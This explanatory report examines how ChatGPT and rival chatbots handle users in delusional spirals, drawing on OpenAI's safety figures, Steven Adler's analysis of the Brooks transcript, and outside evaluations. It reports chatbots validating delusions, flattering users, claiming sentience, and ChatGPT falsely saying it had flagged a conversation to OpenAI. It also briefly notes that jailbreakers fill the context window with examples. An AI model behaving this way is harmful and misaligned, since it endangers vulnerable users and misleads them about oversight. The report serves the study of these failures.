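Many paying subscribers resented being switched to a different model. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes people who wanted to stay with the model they had chosen, but could not turn the routing off and often could not tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose the model that fits their tolerance for risk. Turley answered that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

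The complaint about secrecy is the stronger one, because OpenAI could have labelled every rerouted reply without weakening the safeguard, and a user who doesn't suspect that the model has changed has no reason to ask. Letting users turn rerouting off is harder to defend, because that option would appeal most to someone deep in a delusional spiral.

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast chat version of GPT-5, to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the router then began sending distressed users of automatic mode or non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, because it did "just as well" on these questions and answered faster. This may have given up an advantage in a case like Brooks's, because the reasoning model was the only one for which OpenAI had published results on admitting failure rather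 than faking success.

The Decoder reported that in December OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, which also ended distress routing for them. All their messages now went to the newer GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI said matched or beat its reasoning models on most safety tests. The handling of distress among these users now depended on how well OpenAI had trained that default model.

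### What OpenAI measured in October

On 27 October, OpenAI published its evidence for the 3 October update in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the more technical *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing model answers, rating responses or advising. A failing answer, below, is one that did not fully comply with OpenAI's own guides to good and bad responses. The figures have different baselines and judges.

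| Result for the October model | Compared with | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| 65% fewer failing answers in difficult mental health conversations, live traffic | GPT-5 of 15 August | OpenAI's estimate |
| 80% fewer failing answers on emotional reliance, live traffic | GPT-5 of 15 August | OpenAI's estimate |
| 39% fewer undesired answers in difficult mental health conversations | GPT-4o | Clinicians |
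| 92% compliance on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations | 27% for GPT-5 of 15 August | Language models |
| Over 95% reliability in long conversations about self-harm and suicide | No earlier figure given | Not stated |

The August version of GPT-5 had a compliance rate of only 27% in these conversations, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter less and its sycophancy scores at launch, a week earlier, were much better than GPT-4o's. Reducing flattery did not solve the problem because a model can stop praising the user and still treat a delusion as a reasonable premise, discuss it politely and help with the next step. Compliance rose to 92% after OpenAI trained the model specifically to recognise distress.

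The contrast is less sharp than it looks because OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, which guaranteed a low starting score. OpenAI also gave no result for GPT-4o, so less flattery may have helped somewhat. The August version was also not quite the same model that received the sycophancy scores. Tangermann writes in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* that OpenAI made GPT-5 more sycophantic after users complained, but he gives no date or measurement.

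Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer failures, a smaller improvement than OpenAI's other figures imply. If GPT-5 had cut failures by 25% from GPT-4o's level in August, and the October update had cut the remainder by 65%, the total reduction would have been about 74%. That calculation combines results from different conversations and different judges, so the gap doesn't show that any figure is wrong. But the clinicians' result is the best single estimate of progress since GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, because it takes that model as its baseline and relies on human judges.

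Clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had chosen between two verdicts at random. A 92% score from an automatic grader therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's guides on questions where experts sometimes disagree.

OpenAI reported the long-conversation result, which sounds the most relevant to Brooks, under self-harm and suicide, and its published chart covers requests for instructions. It published no equivalent figure for delusions. A request for a self-harm method is recognisable even after hundreds of messages, but a delusional spiral may contain no single message that a model should refuse, only a premise it should have questioned days earlier.

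Delusions got more attention in other OpenAI documents. The addendum's mental health test includes isolated delusions as well as psychosis and mania, so it could cover someone like Brooks whether or not he was ill. On 27 October OpenAI also extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania. Under this guidance, models should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing false ideas. In its sample conversation, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT says plainly that this is not possible, suggests breathing and grounding exercises, and recommends talking to a doctor or a trusted friend. Brooks also needed to be told plainly that his ideas were false, but he gave no cue by panicking, and his ideas involved mathematics he could not check.

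The rate of invented answers on a test of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52% with the update, according to the addendum. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for August 2026 record two later changes to the Model Spec that relate more directly to what misled Brooks. OpenAI clarified its guidance on false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

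OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The estimate does not show how many of them ChatGPT made worse, since many would have been ill anyway.

Detection is also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledged, because the condition is rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people. It could also miss many real cases, especially among users who sound cheerful and coherent.

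### Altman's claim and the demand for proof

On 14 October, two weeks before these figures came out, Sam Altman claimed that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and concluded that it could safely relax restrictions in most cases. The plans included erotica for verified adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). After a backlash, he said that this was not a retreat from mental health guardrails, Fortune (2025) reported. He had some basis for claiming that the problems had been mitigated, since the updated model had begun reaching users on 3 October, but the public could not yet examine that basis.

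Steven Adler, who had studied Brooks's chats, responded in a New York Times essay the day after the figures appeared. He wrote that people deserve more than a company's word and added, as quoted by Tangermann, "Prove it". He called the new data a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had given no comparison with earlier months. In the essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he proposes regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, and notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety problems.

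Adler's objection holds for the number of users in distress, but not for the quality of ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI did compare between August and October. Better answers should reduce harm, but they don't show whether fewer people were losing touch with reality, and OpenAI estimated that number at only one point in time. Although OpenAI had not been looking for distress in the spring, it could still have run its new detector on a sample of any older conversations it had kept, much as it ran its new tests on the August model.

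In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, raises the problem of relying on a company's own data. She quotes Adler's earlier warning that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company" and sets it beside OpenAI's headline claim of 65–80% fewer failing answers. Raicu is repeating Adler's argument, not adding separate evidence. OpenAI did publish some unflattering numbers, including the 27% and an estimate that implied half a million people in possible crisis, but it also wrote the guides, chose the test conversations and decided which results to release.

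The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the study of heavy users found that the newer model responded significantly better in simulated mental health crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Platformer had hoped for updated prevalence figures within six months or a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months later, announced tests that simulate extended mental health conversations but gave no new estimate of how many users were in crisis.

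## Outside tests: the transcript and the newer models

OpenAI ran its own tests and chose which results to publish, but there is also evidence from outside the company. Brooks let Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, study his full transcript, and several research teams have since tested models from OpenAI and its competitors on delusional conversations.

### Adler's analysis of the transcript

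Adler published his analysis in October 2025. He ran classifiers on a conversation of more than 200 messages. OpenAI had developed the classifiers earlier that year in research with MIT and released them publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness".

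A classifier like this is typically a language model with one narrow task. It receives a message, often with a few earlier ones for context, and a definition of the behaviour to look for, and it returns a label or a score. It only has to check whether the chatbot keeps agreeing with the user, not whether a theory of numbers is sound. That suits a case like Brooks's, where judging the content took a mathematician.

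Agreement is not always a fault, since a chatbot should agree with a student whose proof is correct. The percentages also lack a baseline from ordinary conversations. But a long run of flags is much stronger evidence of a problem than a single flag. If the classifier flagged, hypothetically, 30% of replies in normal use, OpenAI could learn almost nothing from one flag, but 85 flags in 100 replies would hardly ever happen by chance and would justify a closer look.

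Adler concluded that OpenAI could have detected the problem as it happened, but told Nolan that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". This is partly an inference. Landymore points out that OpenAI had not said whether it used these classifiers at all, so there may have been no live signal to disconnect. Either way, nothing intervened. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a later simulation study, suggests that acting on such a signal would help. It paired three models, including GPT-5, with simulated users based on real people's Reddit posts. Over 34 turns, feeding a score for delusional language back into the chatbot's replies weakened the drift towards delusion.

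His second finding was ChatGPT's false self-reporting. According to extracts from his post in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), ChatGPT told Brooks that his expressions of distress had automatically set off an internal moderation flag, and that it had also triggered one manually. ChatGPT cannot flag a conversation itself or detect whether an automatic system has done so, so it had no basis for either claim.

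ChatGPT's false claims to have reported a conversation to OpenAI can do practical harm, because a user who thinks the company is already reviewing the case has less reason to contact it. Brooks was not the only user misled. Adler describes another distressed user, killed by police gunfire in April 2025, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Adler's third finding was that OpenAI's support staff handled Brooks's complaint badly. Brooks wrote to the company about a "severe psychological impact", offered full transcripts, and explained that ChatGPT had urged him to contact government agencies and build science-fiction weapons. After an automated exchange, support told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and how to manage its stored memories. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. The next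 reply was a general message about hallucination that encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

That advice was particularly inadequate because a thumbs-down applies to one answer and Brooks was reporting three weeks of them. OpenAI had also just learned from its April update that thumbs ratings could push a model towards flattery.

Adler's main recommendations follow from these findings, and OpenAI's record on them is mixed:

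- **Be truthful about what ChatGPT can do.** OpenAI has adopted this as guidance, in the section on capabilities and limits that it added to the Model Spec in August 2026. Guidance does not guarantee behaviour, however.
- **Staff support teams properly.** Outsiders cannot check this. When OpenAI responded to Adler's findings, it listed improvements to ChatGPT but none to support.
- **Use the safety tools the company has already built.** OpenAI has adopted part of this. It now looks for acute distress and estimates how often answers fail in live traffic, but it has not announced that a run of over-validating replies triggers any action.
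- **Nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones.** The break reminder covers the first half. It does not suggest a new chat, so a user can take a break and return to the same story.

### Why a fresh chat gives a different answer

OpenAI told Adler that Brooks had used an earlier version, which implies that the fault lay in a particular model. The Times experiment is evidence against that, because two rival companies' models also went along with the theory when they joined the conversation partway through. Gemini, however, had rejected the theory in a new conversation.

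Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) explain in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* why the starting point matters. A model can process only a limited stretch of conversation at once, called its context window. The more of that text points in one direction, the more strongly it shapes the next reply. People who try to break a model's safety rules exploit this by filling the window with examples of the behaviour they want. Brooks was not trying to do this, but his conversation supplied thousands of examples of ChatGPT agreeing with him.

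The first version of ChatGPT had a context window of about 3,000 words, so a shared fantasy would soon have fallen outside it. GPT-4o's window held roughly 94,000 words, enough for days of conversation but less than a tenth of what ChatGPT wrote to Brooks. By the end, the sober explanation of pi had probably fallen outside the window, leaving only text that assumed the discovery was real.

This limits what short tests can show. Columbia Magazine describes experiments by the Columbia University psychiatrists Amandeep Jutla, Elaine Shen and Ragy Girgis and their colleagues, who write prompts with clear signs of delusional thinking and analyse how chatbots respond. Jutla thinks a chatbot should gently pause the conversation, explain that it is neither a person nor a therapist, and point the user to a hotline or similar help. A model that fails such a test is clearly unsafe, but one that passes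 may still fail ten days into a conversation. Brooks's opening question about pi would not have counted as a sign of delusional thinking.

### GPT-5 in autumn 2025

Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, produced the most direct challenge to the "earlier version" reply almost by accident, when they needed a long delusional conversation for an experiment. In September 2025 a researcher created one in the ordinary ChatGPT interface by playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The model was the fast version of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o a month earlier.

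Over 116 turns, GPT-5 took the name Anima, claimed an emerging consciousness and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. This clearly resembles Brooks's exchanges with "Lawrence". The transcript shows that the replacement model could still behave this way despite its much better sycophancy scores, but not how often it would do so with a real user, because the researcher was steering the conversation towards delusion.

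*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between the two models. The team, based mainly at Princeton University, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A third model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiracy theories, manic or psychotic ideas, or a pseudoscientific theory. Research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded every answer. The team repeated the conversations through the API, the programming interface that developers use and most researchers rely on for tests.

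In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour per turn as GPT-5, taking severity into account. Negative behaviour meant flattery, escalation, harmful advice or treating a delusion as true. The models suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, whereas GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on, which is clearly better when a delusion is getting worse.

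GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and flattered the user more often than it pushed back. Its good behaviour could also be superficial. When one simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital while still typing, GPT-5 responded encouragingly without questioning the account.

Two of the team's other results affect how far such tests can be trusted. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API, so API tests may exaggerate the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-5's API results also changed over time. In mid-August it showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by early October the ratio had roughly reversed. The improvement was probably real, since OpenAI's own compliance figures also rose steeply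 between August and October. But the model's name stayed the same, so a test result for "GPT-5" is hard to interpret without a date.

### GPT-5.2 and the Lee transcript

Nicholls and colleagues used the Lee transcript to test five models in December 2025. Each model received 12 worrying messages from Lee under three conditions: with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns and after all 116. Four more messages were tested only after the full transcript. Each model received the transcript as its own past conversation, so all five had the same history. Human raters, who did not know which model had written which answer, scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behaviour.

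| Model | Average risk (lower is better) | Average safety (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |

The gap between OpenAI's two models widened as the conversation grew. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full transcript. When Lee asked whether he might be unwell, GPT-4o assured him that "the glitches are real", much as ChatGPT had reassured Brooks. GPT-5.2 became safer with more history, because it treated Lee's earlier messages as signs of illness. It also apologised for earlier replies as if they were its own, although GPT-5 had written them.

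ChatGPT had drafted Brooks's warnings to security agencies without objection, and one of the tasks closely matches that request. Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family. GPT-5.2 declined to present the simulation as fact and instead drafted a letter in which Lee admitted that his thoughts had become frightening and that he needed support.

This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, and it comes from outside the company. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Luke Nicholls said the progress shows that safer behaviour is technically feasible, so it is reasonable to hold AI companies to it. He also warned that features designed to increase intimacy could raise the risk again, because people trust a chatbot more when they like it.

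The GPT-4o in the test was the original May 2024 release, which flattered users less than the 2025 versions, so the comparison may understate the progress since Brooks's time. But the result has limits, because all the tests ran through the API with only one fictional user, and the team almost always generated only one answer per message. *SimAI* (2026) used the same scoring framework with 42 simulated users and also found GPT-4o riskier than Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it did not include a newer OpenAI model.

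Lee was also easier to recognise as unwell than Brooks. He talked about psychiatric medication, thoughts from outside his head and a malevolent reflection in the mirror. GPT-5.2 was most lenient when it had no history to go on, and tended then to read strange claims as philosophy or metaphor. When Lee announced a grand mission, it offered to help him turn the mission into a creative manifesto. Brooks was in a similar position in his first days, with an ambitious idea and no obvious symptoms.

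### Real conversations and GPT-5.4

The best evidence so far on how typical Brooks was comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University. The team collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, and the team checked a sample by hand.

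These cases resemble Brooks's in many ways. Nine of the 19 people had developed pseudoscientific theories, and two felt they had to alert the authorities. Sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, or more than 70% according to Stanford University's project page, which is close to what Adler found with different classifiers. Other features were less like Brooks's case, which centered mainly on mathematics and danger. The chatbots claimed to be sentient in 21% of their messages, and conversations tended to last much longer after declarations of romance or friendship.

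The sample cannot show how common any of this is among ChatGPT users. Many participants came from a support group, and Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants, which may have brought in people with experiences like his. Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o, but about a tenth came from GPT-5, so real spirals, not only Lee's, continued on the newer model.

Much of the same team then used these logs to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, most of them no longer than 20 messages. The researchers gave each model the real conversation up to a given user message and had it write the next reply, which another model judged. OpenAI partly funded the work.

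GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of its replies. GPT-4o did so in 50.3% when the researchers ran it on the same material, and the original chatbots had done so in 86.2%. The fair comparison is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, a drop of about 69%. The researchers had chosen the material because the original replies were bad, so almost any new replies would have looked better, even from the same model. The original chatbots may also have had memories and system prompts that the test left out.

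GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%, so OpenAI's models got worse on this measure before they improved. OpenAI's "earlier version" reply is right about the improvement since GPT-4o, but a newer model is not necessarily safer.

A rate of 15.6% is still high for people already in a spiral, though it might have been lower if GPT-5.4 had handled the whole conversation. As in OpenAI's offline evaluations, the user's messages were fixed, so even if GPT-5.4 challenged a delusion, the next prompt still contained the original chatbot's flattering answer. The judge also agreed with human labels only 78% of the time.

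Each additional 100 messages of history raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, whereas GPT-5.2 had become safer as Lee's story unfolded. The two tests used different material as well as different models. Lee's transcript built up to an unmistakable crisis, and his test messages were meant to be alarming. Real logs are messier, and more of their messages look harmless in isolation. Brooks's long discussions of code and encryption were closer to the real logs, so the GPT-5.4 result is probably the better guide to his case.

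Brooks had more than 5,000 exchanges with ChatGPT, far more than even the longer simulations include. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) has scenarios in which plausible requests hide the delusion, which makes it useful for a case like his, but those scenarios last 12 turns. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which covers the later GPT-5.5, uses 16 turns, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) uses a script of 30 messages. None of these studies tests OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

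*DelusionEval* also casts doubt on the idea behind OpenAI's September 2025 distress routing, that more reasoning solves the problem. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason harder lowered its rate of delusional behaviour by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. The visible reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 suggests one explanation. It often justified going along with a user by classifying the conversation as creative writing or role play. Nicholls and colleagues saw something similar in Grok, which sometimes labelled the user as seeming to role-play but never checked. OpenAI had also used the term "role play" in its comment on Brooks.
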